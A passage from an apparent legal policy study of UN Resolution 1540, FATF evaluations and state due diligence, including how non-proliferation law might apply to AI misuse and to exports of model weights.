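Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention (1972) requires each party to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition or retention of biological weapons anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. This covers private people but does not explicitly require criminal penalties, and the convention has no inspectorate to check the measures. The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) is stricter. Under Article VII, a party must forbid everyone on its territory to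 do anything the treaty forbids to a state, back the ban with criminal law, and apply that law to its own citizens abroad. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) has no comparable article.

Pakistan's argument was therefore strong for chemical weapons, weaker for biological weapons and wrong for nuclear ones. It also did not apply to states that had never joined the treaties, and neither Pakistan nor India had joined the nuclear treaty.

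### What Resolution 1540 orders

The UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1540* on April 28, 2004. It defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activities that the resolution covers. The definition depends on the activity rather than the person's job, so a government scientist who sells bomb designs for his own profit is a non-state actor when he makes the sale.

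Paragraph 1 bars governments from giving "any form of support" to non-state actors who try to develop, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means of delivering them.

Paragraph 2 requires every state to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using these weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, assistance and finance. Because the prohibition applies "in particular" to terrorist purposes, it also covers people with other motives, and states can apply it without agreeing on what terrorism is. The paragraph uses only the word "prohibit", although the American and British ambassadors described the resolution as requiring states to criminalize this conduct.

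| Instrument | States bound | Private conduct covered | Law required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Parties | Developing, making, acquiring or keeping biological weapons | Any necessary measures |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Parties | Anything the treaty forbids to a state | Criminal law, including for citizens abroad |
| Terrorist Financing Convention, 1999 | Parties | Funding attacks that the treaty defines | Criminal law |
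| Resolution 1373, 2001 | All | Funding, planning, preparing, supporting or committing undefined terrorist acts | Criminal law |
| Resolution 1540, 2004 | All | Making, obtaining, moving or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or helping with this | Effective laws that prohibit it |

Passing the law that paragraph 2 requires is an obligation of result, while enforcing it effectively is closer to an obligation of conduct.

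Paragraph 3 requires states to account for sensitive items, secure them in storage and transport, police their borders, and control exports, including the related finance and shipping. Export laws must carry "criminal or civil penalties". These duties extend to "related materials", which the resolution defines as materials, equipment and technology that could be used to design, develop, produce or use the weapons or their means of delivery. The items must also be covered by relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements, or appear on national control lists.

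The resolution does not list the materials that states must control. During the Council's debate, South Africa's ambassador pointed out that hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics use materials with both peaceful and military uses. He said that officials need a list to know exactly what to control, and that without one states would produce many conflicting lists. Peru raised the same concern. The sponsors responded with paragraph 6, which calls on states to develop national lists "when necessary". The scope of the binding duty in paragraph 3 therefore depends on lists that paragraph 6 only encourages states to write.

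Paragraph 4 set up the 1540 Committee, made up of all fifteen Council members, and asked each state to send it a first report within six months. The Council gave the committee two years, but has since extended its mandate to November 30, 2032, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Paragraph 5 protects the existing weapons treaties and the agencies that oversee them. Most of the remaining paragraphs only recommend action, such as richer states helping poorer ones and governments telling industry and the public about their legal duties.

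### What four governments wanted

The five permanent members negotiated the draft among themselves for about five months before opening it to wider discussion. Other states were unhappy about this, and several asked for a public debate. The debate took place six days before the vote and had about 50 speakers, according to UN News' *Threats from non-state users of WMDs discussed in UN Security Council* (2004).

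The United States wanted every country to criminalize proliferation, control its exports and secure its sensitive materials. Its ambassador insisted on Chapter VII because the duties had to be binding, but he assured the other members that the resolution was "not about enforcement". States could choose laws that suited their legal systems, and those without the money or expertise could ask for help. The resolution was also meant to cover states that had not joined a particular treaty.

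China supported adopting a resolution but did not sponsor this one. It wanted broad consultation and protection for developing countries' right to use dual-use science and technology for peaceful purposes. It also persuaded the sponsors to delete a reference to interdiction (stopping and searching suspicious shipments). Paragraph 10 of the final text calls instead for "cooperative action" against trafficking, within international law. The UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004), held for the vote, shows that the United States and China accepted this paragraph but interpreted it differently. The American ambassador cited it as he urged governments to "stop, impede, intercept and otherwise prevent" the trade, and he recommended an American-led interdiction programme. China's ambassador stressed peaceful means, equality and dialogue.

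Pakistan had the most to lose. It was a nuclear-armed state outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its citizens had just been caught selling nuclear technology. Its ambassador doubted the Council's right to prescribe legislation. He denied that the threat was imminent and feared that Chapter VII could later be used to justify sanctions or force. He also asked what "related materials" meant and refused to accept lists drawn up by supplier groups that Pakistan did not belong to.

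Pakistan voted for the resolution after the sponsors revised the text three times. One change grouped the binding paragraphs together to show where the obligations ended. Another added the word "henceforth" to the preamble, which Pakistan took to mean that the resolution did not apply to past events. On that reading, the resolution did not cover Khan's earlier sales. Pakistan also said it would not accept inspections of its nuclear facilities.

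India supported the aim and had proposed General Assembly resolutions on keeping such weapons from terrorists. But it was not on the Council in 2004, so it had no vote on a text that would bind it. Its ambassador said India would not accept outside standards on matters within its parliament's jurisdiction if they went against its constitution, interests or sovereignty. He also thought the Council should not prescribe export controls, because supplier countries had often used them to deny technology to responsible states.

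These objections are likely to return in any negotiation over AI. Governments that lead in a technology tend to want controls on its spread, while those catching up worry that the controls will keep them behind. Controls on open-weight models could make governments that are behind more suspicious, because for many countries a free download is the easiest way to get a strong model.

### Can fifteen governments legislate for the rest?

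Critics of both resolutions objected that the Council had become a world legislature. Lawyers had long assumed that the international system has no legislature, according to Talmon (2005) in *The Security Council as World Legislature*. Marschik (2005) points out in *The Security Council as World Legislator* that until 2001 even the Council's boldest measures, such as creating war crimes tribunals, were tied to a specific conflict. Resolutions 1373 and 1540 instead impose general duties with no geographic or time limit, which is why Duijzentkunst (2008) calls them legislative in *Interpretation of legislative Security Council resolutions*.

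The objection is partly about legal authority. Algeria's ambassador supported the resolution as an exceptional measure, but said that the UN Charter makes the Council responsible for peace and security without giving it a mandate to legislate for everyone. The objection is also about fairness. States outside the Council can opt out of a treaty but not a Chapter VII resolution, while the five permanent members can veto any rule they don't want applied to themselves. India's ambassador asked "who will monitor the monitors?", and the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, records the worry that the resolution would legitimize possession of these weapons by some states but not others.

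The sponsors' main answer was that the Council could act faster than states could negotiate a treaty. Singapore agreed that a treaty would be ideal but said that negotiating one could take years. Thomas Franck reminded a panel of lawyers in November 2004 that the law of the sea treaty had taken twelve years. The British ambassador argued that only the Council could act with the necessary speed and authority. France added that the Council was setting the goals and leaving each state to choose its own laws and penalties. Opinio Juris' *Legislator of Last Resort* (2007) reports a further defence, that non-proliferation is a narrow field with close links to the Council's work on peace and security.

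The members who voted for Resolution 1540 disagreed about whether the UN Security Council was legislating for all states. After the vote, Spain's ambassador said that the Council was "legislating for the entire international community" and welcomed the consensus for that reason. At the same meeting, Pakistan's ambassador said that the Council "cannot legislate for the world". Opinion outside the Council was also divided. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, found that most delegations in the open debate supported the substance and that most had reservations about the procedure.

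The resolutions are treated as binding despite the legal objection. Wang (2025), in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council*, denies that the Council has acquired a general power to legislate but concludes that these resolutions bind states. The practical objection is harder to answer, because the Council cannot enact national laws itself. Chesterman (2006), in *The Security Council as World Legislator*, notes that governments can ignore a Council that stretches its powers too far. He reports Franck's suggestion that the Council should have to consult other states before adopting general rules. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) expected the effect of Resolution 1540 to depend largely on the monitoring committee and on states willing to support it.

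The sponsors' case would be weaker for a general resolution on AI, because millions of people use AI models lawfully, while almost everyone agrees that private people should not have nuclear weapons. A resolution limited to a few grave acts would be easier to defend as a matter of peace and security. But Wang thinks political changes have made any expansion of the Council's legislative role impossible, and notes that the Council has largely avoided legislative resolutions for the past decade.

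### How far Resolution 1540 already reaches AI

Paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 requires states to prohibit certain conduct regardless of the tools used, so it already covers some misuse of AI, even though the resolution does not mention software or AI.

The clearest case is a person who follows a model's instructions to produce a nerve agent. He is developing and manufacturing a chemical weapon, just as he would be if he had used a textbook. His state must have a law against this and enforce it, whether he downloaded the model or paid for access to it.

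It is less clear when the crime begins, because paragraph 2 covers attempts but does not define them. Many legal systems require a substantial step towards the crime, and typing questions into a chatbot may not be one. A person who spends a month asking a model how to make a virus more contagious, and buys nothing, may have committed no offence that the resolution requires states to create. Resolution 1373 also covers planning and preparation, but only for terrorist acts. A state that wants to intervene this early against someone without a terrorist motive will probably need a law that goes further than either resolution requires.

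Paragraph 2 also covers people who "assist" a prohibited activity. An engineer would be assisting a group if he retrained an open-weight model on toxicology data for it, knowing that it wanted to poison a water supply, even if he never handled a chemical. The Chemical Weapons Convention supports this reading because it forbids states to assist anyone "in any way" with a banned activity and requires them to extend the ban to private people.

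The law is less certain for helpers who do not know what they are supporting. A cloud company may rent computers to the same group, believing it is a university laboratory. Resolution 1540 does not specify how much a helper must know, whereas the Terrorist Financing Convention requires intention or knowledge. National criminal law usually requires something similar for accomplices, so most states would not find the company guilty unless it knew of the plan. A government could still regulate the company under other laws, for example by requiring it to check its customers.

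The publisher of a general-purpose model isn't developing a weapon and usually doesn't know of anyone who is. If releasing such a model counted as assistance, so would supplying chemistry textbooks and laboratory glassware, and nothing in the debates suggests that the Council meant this. Release might count as assistance if a developer trained a model specifically to design nerve agents and advertised it to people who wanted them, even without a particular buyer in mind.

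Resolution 1540 does not apply to many other harms. In the invented case of the attack on hospital computers, the attacker used no nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, so the resolution did not require state A to prohibit his conduct. A model is also not a "means of delivery", since that term covers only missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems specially designed to deliver such weapons. Resolution 1373 would apply only if the attack counted as terrorism, which depends largely on A's own definition.

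### Whether model weights are "technology"

A state might still have to control a model's weights under paragraph 3 if they were "related materials". The definition of that term includes technology, which could cover weights even though they are a list of numbers. Export officials already apply the word "technology" to blueprints, formulas and technical instructions, which people can send by email.

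There are reasonable arguments for and against treating model weights as technology under export-control agreements, which commonly define technology as specific information that someone needs to develop, produce or use a product. The weights of a model built to design toxins might meet that definition, because they hold such information in a form that a computer can use. The weights of a general model fit that definition less easily. They may help a user make a weapon, but they also help users write essays and repair software, and nobody can read weapon instructions directly from the numbers.

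Even if weights are technology, they must also be covered by a relevant treaty or arrangement, or be on a national control list. The major supplier agreements provide little coverage because they generally exempt information in the public domain, and a developer can argue that weights it has put on a public website are exempt.

That leaves national lists, and the resolution does not say whose list counts. Its wording could be read to require every state to control model weights once one state lists them, but the drafting history weighs against that reading. Pakistan and India both refused to be bound by lists they had not accepted, and the sponsors assured states that the resolution would not force them into arrangements they had not joined. The better reading is that each state must apply its own list and the agreements it has accepted.

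In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models to much of the world. The rule covered models trained with at least 10^26 calculations, more than almost any model then known. For a few months, it placed their weights in the "technology" group of the US control list, partly because of concern that advanced models could help people make weapons of mass destruction. So at least one government has judged that model weights can be technology under export controls.

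But the rule exempted published weights and any closed model less capable than the best open-weight model. The second exemption makes sense, since a licence would achieve little if a foreign buyer could download something better for free. It also means that each strong open release would have narrowed the rule's coverage.

In May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. While the entry was on the list, one could argue that Resolution 1540 required the United States to control the weights it covered. That argument no longer held once the entry was gone. A duty that depends on national lists can therefore change with a government's trade policy, and other states have no clear ground for complaint.

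Paragraph 3 would suit open-weight models poorly even if every state listed their weights, because no government can account for all the copies. Paragraph 2, which requires states to ban making weapons and helping others make them, is more useful for these models, provided that states have passed those laws and enforce them.

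## How well states carried out those orders, 2004 to 2026

By late October 2025, 185 of the 193 UN member states had sent at least one report on how they carry out Resolution 1540, according to the chair of the 1540 Committee (2025). The Council had asked for first reports within six months, so the remaining eight were more than twenty years late. States reported much faster on Resolution 1373, the terrorism resolution. By mid-2003, less than two years after the Council adopted it, every UN member had reported to the Counter-Terrorism Committee, which the Council set up to monitor the resolution.

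Many of the reports that states have filed under Resolution 1540 are old. Of the 430 received by April 2016, 331 dated from 2004 to 2008, and 63 states had reported only once, according to the 1540 Committee's *Review of the status of implementation of UN SC resolution 1540 (2004)* (2016). Liberia last reported in 2013, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The committee's experts therefore rely increasingly on laws and other official information that governments have published elsewhere.

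### How the committee fills in a matrix

The experts enter their findings in the 1540 matrix, a table that the committee keeps for each state. In 2016 each matrix had up to 332 fields for the duties in paragraphs 2 and 3 of the resolution. Most fields combine one type of weapon with one duty, such as prohibiting the possession of biological weapons. The matrix records the law and the enforcement measures separately.

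The experts draft the entries from the state's reports and other official sources. A working group of the committee reviews the draft, and the state can comment and add information. The committee then approves the matrix and publishes it if the state consents.

The 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices* explains the four possible entries in a field. An "X" means the committee considers that the state has taken a relevant step or cited a legal basis for one. A question mark means the laws cited may be incomplete or irrelevant. "NA" means the duty does not apply because the state has declared in a binding instrument that it has no such materials or facilities. A blank means the experts did not have enough information.

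Suppose a state's penal code punishes possession of "poisonous weapons" with ten years in prison. The experts could enter an X for the prohibition in the state's matrix and another under enforcement, because the committee counts penalties as enforcement measures. Both entries would be correct even if the country's police had never opened a case and could not recognize a nerve agent. The code might also omit some chemicals that the resolution covers. The committee warns that an X does not mean a state has fully met its obligation, and says that the matrices do not measure compliance.

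The totals can also change when no law has changed. Some of the measures the experts added by 2016 came from statutes passed before 2010 that the previous matrices had missed. The number of states with laws to account for the production of biological materials fell from at least 62 in 2011 to 52 in 2016. The committee attributed the decline in biological measures to a stricter reading of the laws and did not report that states had repealed any.

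### What the 2016 figures show

The 2016 review breaks down the results by weapon. In the table, the first number in each pair is the number of states with a law, and the second is the number with penalties or other enforcement measures. The last three rows count only laws or lists.

| Duty | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibit manufacture | 146 / 117 | 161 / 142 | 129 / 105 |
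| Prohibit possession | 135 / 122 | 151 / 141 | 116 / 103 |
| Prohibit use | 151 / 139 | 175 / 159 | 152 / 135 |
| Prohibit assistance | 148 / 139 | 166 / 156 | 146 / 138 |
| Prohibit financing | 158 / 155 | 166 / 161 | 161 / 156 |
| Account for production of materials | 179 / 108 | 104 / 101 | 52 / 47 |
| Protect materials physically | 94 / 83 | 55 / 52 | 50 / 44 |
| Have export control legislation | 137 | 130 | 103 |
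| License exports | 114 | 112 | 83 |
| Include technology in export controls | 73 | 71 | 70 |

States had done best at passing prohibitions. Across all three weapon types, the committee recorded 66% of the possible measures under paragraph 2, compared with 42% for accounting for and securing materials and 43% for border and export controls. Securing materials is more expensive because it requires inspectors, locks, records and trained staff year after year.

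Biological measures lag behind chemical ones in nearly every category. Twelve years after the resolution, 77 states still had no recorded law against private possession of biological weapons, and 143 had no recorded law on the physical protection of biological materials. The treaties probably explain part of the gap, since the Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter than the Biological Weapons Convention and has an international inspectorate. Biological materials are also harder to account for, because a small sample can grow into a large one and many hospitals and laboratories have legitimate reasons to keep them.

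The largest gap between law and enforcement was in accounting for nuclear materials, where 179 states had a legal measure but only 108 had an enforcement measure. Most of the legal measures were agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. A government can sign such an agreement without creating any penalty for a company that breaks it.

Some states also relied on counter-terrorism laws. The committee found that these laws generally require proof of terrorist intent, whereas Resolution 1540 does not. A country with only such laws might be unable to convict someone who made a toxin out of curiosity or to poison a business rival.

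Export controls on intangible goods were weaker still. Fewer than two states in five included technology for any of the three weapon types in their controls. Only 60 had some form of catch-all control, which lets officials stop an unlisted item when they suspect that the buyer wants it for a weapon. UNODA reports that six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, had passed export control legislation by March 2026. It also reports that in May 2026 Albania's deputy defence minister told a regional conference that people in south-eastern Europe still did not understand export controls well enough.

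In 2016, the 1540 Committee recorded 48% of all possible measures. The share ranged from 28% in Africa to 85% in the group of Western European and similar states. These totals are a poor guide to danger because they give every field equal weight and don't account for a state's industry. A small island with no chemical plants can score badly without presenting much risk. But the committee points out that smugglers can ship goods through a country that makes none of them, so a small state with a busy port may present more risk than its industry alone would.

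### Three reviews and a divided committee

The committee has carried out three comprehensive reviews, in 2009, 2016 and 2022. The average number of measures recorded per state rose from 93 in 2008 to 134 in 2011 and 159 in 2016. After the second review, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2325, which called on states to strengthen their controls. A United Nations (2016) summary of the Council meeting mentions the growing number of binding laws and the lack of progress in securing materials.

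The third review was due in 2021, but the pandemic delayed it. The Council twice extended the committee's mandate for less than a year so that it could finish the review, as Security Council Report's *November 2022 Monthly Forecast* (2022) describes. Members then argued for more than two months over the final text. Russia worked hard to weaken it, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2022), and the agreed recommendations were fairly general. The committee approved the report on November 29, 2022, one day before the Council renewed the committee's mandate for ten years.

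The main dispute was over how much freedom the experts should have. They need the committee's approval for their proposals, and any member can object. The United States complained that no other Council committee worked under such constraints. China and Russia opposed major changes to the committee's role, and Russia did not want it to become "an invigilator, controller or judge" of states' internal affairs.

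This arrangement also makes it easy for the committee to stall. A British diplomat told UNODA that in 2025 its members went through six drafts of an annual work programme without agreeing on one. They agreed on a programme for 2026 after a single draft, which the British team had written to avoid the contentious subjects. In March 2026 the committee still had no chair for the year, so the United States, which held the Council's presidency that month, delivered the committee's annual briefing. The group of experts also had vacancies.

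The committee must complete its next comprehensive review before December 2027, according to the United Nations' *9204th Meeting (AM)*. It has begun updating every state's matrix and has asked governments to send new information by the end of May 2026.

Governments can also ask for help, but few do. In August 2025, the committee told the Council that 24 states had made 33 requests for assistance and 48 had submitted plans for carrying out the resolution, according to the United Nations' *9973rd Meeting (AM)*.

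### AI in the committee's work

In 2016 the committee warned that people could misuse rapid advances in science and technology, and said states should pay constant attention to these advances. It did not say what new laws they might require. By 2022 the wording used to refer to new and emerging technologies had become contentious and was one of the points that held up the review.

More specific work on AI has come from UN offices outside the committee. UNODA's support unit took part in a June 2026 symposium on how AI and other technologies affect Resolution 1540. It has also proposed an AI tool to help customs and licensing officials identify controlled items, and is seeking government funding for it. The *1540 Compass*, a journal from the UN's crime research institute (UNICRI), devoted an issue to new technologies, including AI. None of this work binds states or provides them with an interpretation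 of the resolution.

### Country visits under Resolution 1373

On terrorism, the Council soon found that written reports were not enough. The Counter-Terrorism Committee received hundreds of them, but many governments tired of answering follow-up questions, and officials in New York could not easily tell whether a reported law worked. In 2004 the Council created a permanent staff of experts, the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED), which made its first country visit, to Morocco, in March 2005 and has since visited well over a hundred countries.

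CTED can visit a state only with its government's consent. Before the visit, CTED's experts study the state's laws and prepare questions. Specialists from bodies such as Interpol often join them. Over several days they meet ministers, prosecutors, police, bank supervisors and border officials, and they may go to an airport or a land crossing. They can ask how an officer checks a passport against a list of wanted people, or how long prosecutors wait for another country to answer a request for evidence. They then write a report with recommendations, which the committee sends to the government.

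These visits can reveal problems that a 1540 matrix cannot, such as a freezing order that takes three weeks to reach the banks. But the reports normally stay confidential unless the state agrees to release them, and the committee gives no public grade. Other governments and the public therefore have little evidence with which to press a state that ignores the recommendations. Confidentiality probably makes officials more candid, and may be why some states agree to a visit.

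### How a mutual evaluation works

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) goes further by testing enforcement and publishing the results. The G7 founded this intergovernmental body in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it took on terrorist financing in October 2001. Its 40 Recommendations are not a treaty, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them, most through regional bodies that apply the same standards. Its main tool is mutual evaluation, in which experts from other states review one state's laws and enforcement.

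The review starts when the government answers a long questionnaire and sends its laws to a team of assessors, usually prosecutors, financial supervisors and police from other countries. The team compares the laws with each Recommendation. For Recommendation 5, on terrorist financing, it checks whether the offence covers money for a lone terrorist as well as for a particular attack, and whether the penalties are severe enough. Each Recommendation gets a technical compliance rating of compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant.

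The assessors then visit the country for about two weeks to judge effectiveness. They rate the country on eleven outcomes as high, substantial, moderate or low. One outcome covers investigating and prosecuting terrorist financing, another covers keeping terrorists from raising and moving money, and a third covers the financing of weapons of mass destruction. The government must provide evidence, such as case files, statistics and frozen accounts, and the assessors interview banks and charities as well as officials. They judge the results against the country's risks, so a handful of prosecutions might be adequate in a low-risk country but very poor in one where armed groups raise money openly.

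The government can dispute the draft, and other countries' delegates debate the difficult ratings at a plenary meeting before the FATF or its regional body publishes the report. After that, a country that passes new laws can ask for higher technical ratings, but it usually has to wait years for the assessors to look at effectiveness again.

Countries with very poor results enter a separate process. In the round of evaluations that began in 2014, a low rating on six of the eleven outcomes was enough to place a country in this process. It normally had a year to improve before the FATF considered listing it. To list a country, the FATF agrees an action plan with the government and publicly names the country as "under increased monitoring", which journalists call the grey list. The country leaves the list when it has completed the plan and a visiting team has confirmed the changes.

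The FATF also keeps a blacklist for the most serious cases, which has included North Korea and Iran for years and Myanmar since October 2022. It asks its members to apply tougher checks to transactions with these countries and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures. It doesn't ask this for countries on the grey list, but many banks charge more or ask more questions when a client sends money to one of them.

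### Pakistan, 2018 to 2022

Pakistan went through each of these stages, but in an unusual order. After the United States, Britain and other governments pressed for a review of its record on terrorist financing, the FATF put Pakistan on the grey list in June 2018, before its mutual evaluation. Assessors from the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering, the FATF's partner body in the region, arrived that October.

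In their October 2019 report, the assessors rated Pakistan compliant with only one of the 40 Recommendations, largely compliant with nine, partially compliant with 26 and non-compliant with four. For effectiveness, they gave it the lowest rating on ten of the eleven outcomes and a moderate rating on the other, international cooperation. Pakistan had prosecuted people for financing terrorism, but the assessors found that its convictions outside Punjab province did not match the risks there.

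Most of the action plan's 27 points required evidence of action rather than new laws. Pakistan had to show that its agencies were investigating terrorist financing, that courts were imposing serious penalties, and that it was seizing assets from groups on the Security Council's sanctions list. Parliament passed a series of laws in 2020, including one that made it easier to exchange evidence with foreign prosecutors. In February of that year, a court in Lahore convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, of terrorist financing. India and the United States had accused him for years of planning the 2008 attacks in Mumbai, and Pakistan had repeatedly detained and released him.

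By June 2021 Pakistan had completed 26 of the 27 points, but the FATF kept it on the list and added a second plan with seven more points, mainly on money laundering. Pakistani ministers complained that the requirements kept changing. A team visited in late summer 2022, and the FATF removed Pakistan from the list that October.

In 2022 the Asia/Pacific Group also raised Pakistan's technical ratings, leaving it compliant or largely compliant with 38 of the 40 Recommendations. Follow-up reports did not reassess effectiveness, so ten outcomes kept their low ratings from 2019. Those ratings understate Pakistan's later enforcement, which had improved enough to satisfy the visiting team, at least on the points in the plan, and they do not show how much further it improved.

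### Whether listing changes anything

FATF listing seems to make governments pass laws. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing sooner than similar unlisted ones. The comparison was easier to make because, from 2010, the FATF chose countries for possible listing largely by how many key Recommendations they had failed. Morse attributes much of the effect to markets, because banks and investors treat a listed country as a greater risk and its government wants them back.

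The financial cost can be considerable. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold's *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund study of 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, estimates that a listed country's capital inflows fall by 7.6% of GDP on average. This effect is very large and hard to separate from a country's other troubles, since governments that neglect financial crime often manage other things badly too. An earlier study of bank payment messages, by Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki (2016), found a smaller effect. Listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change.

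The evidence on behaviour is weaker. In its *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022), the FATF concluded that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. But 97% of the 120 countries it had assessed had low or moderate ratings for how well banks and other businesses prevented money laundering and terrorist financing. Since the FATF writes the standards and benefits from showing that they work, its admission of limited effectiveness is more credible than its praise for the new laws.

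A government under pressure may also do whatever improves its rating with the least effort, such as passing a statute. Prosecutors can raise the number of convictions by charging minor offenders with simple cases, while a well-connected financier stays free. Pakistan's plan partly avoided this problem by including questions about particular groups and their leaders.

### The cost to charities and poor countries

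The FATF's early standards described charities as particularly vulnerable to abuse by terrorists. Many governments responded with rules for the whole sector, including new registration requirements and limits on foreign funding. Banks also closed charities' accounts or delayed their transfers, because a small aid group brings in little revenue and could expose the bank to a large fine. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, an American association, two-thirds of US nonprofits working abroad reported trouble with financial services.

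Some governments used the standards against their critics. After a critical evaluation in 2019, Turkey passed a law whose title referred to the financing of weapons of mass destruction. Much of the law dealt with associations in general, and it let the interior ministry suspend their staff during terrorism investigations. Human rights groups objected that Turkish prosecutors routinely brought terrorism charges against activists and journalists.

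In 2016, the FATF stopped describing charities as particularly vulnerable. After studying the unintended effects of its standards, it rewrote the Recommendation on charities in 2023 to require focused measures that match the risk. This should help charities where governments acted out of caution, but it will help less where governments wanted the broader powers anyway.

Poor countries need data systems, lawyers and investigators to satisfy the assessors, and the staff may have to leave more urgent work. A country that is listed loses income that could have paid for these staff and systems. In 2024 the FATF decided to focus listing in its current round of evaluations on its own members, high-income countries and countries with financial sectors above $10 billion. It will not normally review the least developed countries for listing unless they present a significant risk, and it will give them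 two years rather than one to improve. The FATF expected the change to halve the number of low-capacity countries it reviews for listing.

### Ukraine v. Russia, 2024

Listing relies on other governments and banks to react. A state can also take another to court, as Ukraine did in January 2017 under the 1999 convention on terrorist financing. It accused Russia of failing to stop people from supplying money and weapons to armed groups in eastern Ukraine. Its case included the missile that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 in July 2014, killing all 298 people on board.

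The International Court of Justice ruled on January 31, 2024, in *Application of the International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism and of the International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination*. Most of the terrorism claims depended on the word "funds", which the convention on terrorism financing defines as "assets of every kind". Ukraine argued that this included weapons and training camps. The court held that the word covers things provided for their monetary value, which could include gold, oil or cryptocurrency, but not the means of carrying out an attack. This removed the missile and all the other weapons from the case.

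A 2019 judgment had already narrowed the dispute by holding that the convention does not cover a state's own financing of terrorism. A state must cooperate to suppress the offence when private people or officials commit it, but Ukraine could not use the treaty to hold Russia itself responsible for paying the groups.

The remaining claims concerned money, and the judges set different thresholds for different duties. Russia had to freeze assets only if it had reasonable grounds to suspect that someone would use them for terrorism, and Ukraine's information was not specific enough to establish this. The information was also insufficient to require Russia to prosecute anyone. Ukraine's requests for legal assistance did not concern funds as the Court defined them.

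The threshold for investigation was lower. Article 9 requires a state to investigate when it receives information that a person who has financed terrorism may be on its territory. In 2014 Ukraine had sent Russia diplomatic notes that named suspects, described how they raised money and gave details of some of the accounts and bank cards. The judges held that these notes were enough to require an investigation. Russia had replied that it could not find or identify some of the people, but the judges said it should have asked Ukraine for any further information it needed. They found by thirteen votes to two that Russia had broken its duty to investigate.

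The judges declared the breach but awarded Ukraine no compensation for it. They noted that Russia still had to investigate allegations supported by enough evidence. By then almost ten years had passed since the notes, and Russia had launched its full-scale invasion.

The decision is still useful to other governments because Ukraine had to show only that it had sent sufficiently detailed information and that Russia had not followed it up. An injured state can prove both largely from its own correspondence. Ukraine did not have to prove that the suspects were guilty or that their money had paid for an attack. The narrow reading of "funds" is also a warning to anyone drafting a pledge on AI that judges may not extend a general word to a tool the drafters did not mention.

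### Laws passed, laws enforced, attacks prevented

Governments can count laws fairly reliably. The resolutions and the threat of listing probably caused many of the new laws, although some states would have acted anyway after September 2001 or because of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Enforcement is harder to judge because a country that convicts nobody of making biological weapons in ten years may have had no offenders or may not have looked for any. The FATF compares a country's cases with its risks, which works tolerably well for terrorist financing because many countries have cases to compare. But attempts by private individuals to build weapons of mass destruction are so rare that almost every country would report zero cases.

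The effect on attacks is even harder to measure. According to the Global Terrorism Index, deaths from terrorism rose from about 3,300 in 2000 to about 32,700 in 2014, while states were passing the laws that Resolution 1373 required. Wars in Iraq, Afghanistan, Syria and Nigeria accounted for most of the deaths, so neither the rise nor the later decline shows whether the laws worked. Police also keep many foiled plots secret, and a person who gives up because a supplier asked for identification leaves no record.

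Single attacks are just as hard to interpret. In April 2025, two and a half years after Pakistan left the grey list, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan-backed militants, and Pakistan denied involvement. Even if the two governments agreed on who was responsible, the attack would not show whether the reforms had worked, because there might have been more attacks without them.

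There have been so few attacks involving weapons of mass destruction that we can learn very little from comparing the years before and after Resolution 1540. Better evidence may come from individual cases where investigators can trace what the police knew and what the law allowed them to do. In 1994 the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, in Matsumoto. Later that year police found chemical traces of sarin near the group's compound, but making sarin was not yet a specific crime in Japan. The police were also wary of raiding a registered religious organization, so a better statute might not have been enough. On March 20, 1995, two days before a planned raid, members of the group released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. In April, Japan's parliament made it a crime to produce or possess sarin.

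## Due diligence in cyberspace and the ransomware test, 2001 to 2026

Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand money for the key, are far more common than private attempts to build weapons of mass destruction. They are therefore better evidence of how governments treat people who harm other countries from their territory. In January 2022, Russia arrested members of the REvil ransomware gang after a request from the United States. By then, governments had been discussing at the UN for almost a decade what they should do in such cases. They had agreed on a norm but not on whether international law required them to follow it.

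### A voluntary norm, 2013 to 2025

In 2013 experts from fifteen governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, wrote in a UN report that states should seek to ensure that non-state actors do not use their territory for unlawful cyber activity. In 2015 a group from twenty governments proposed eleven voluntary norms. Norm (c), adapted from the Corfu Channel judgment, is that states should not knowingly allow anyone to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts committed with information and communications technologies.

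The judges in Corfu Channel wrote of an obligation, but the experts wrote only "should". CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, Estonia, stresses this difference in *Due diligence*. The experts probably chose the weaker verb deliberately, because elsewhere in their report they used "must" when telling states not to commit wrongful acts through proxies. The General Assembly then called on all members to be guided by the experts' report, which gave the norms political weight without making them law.

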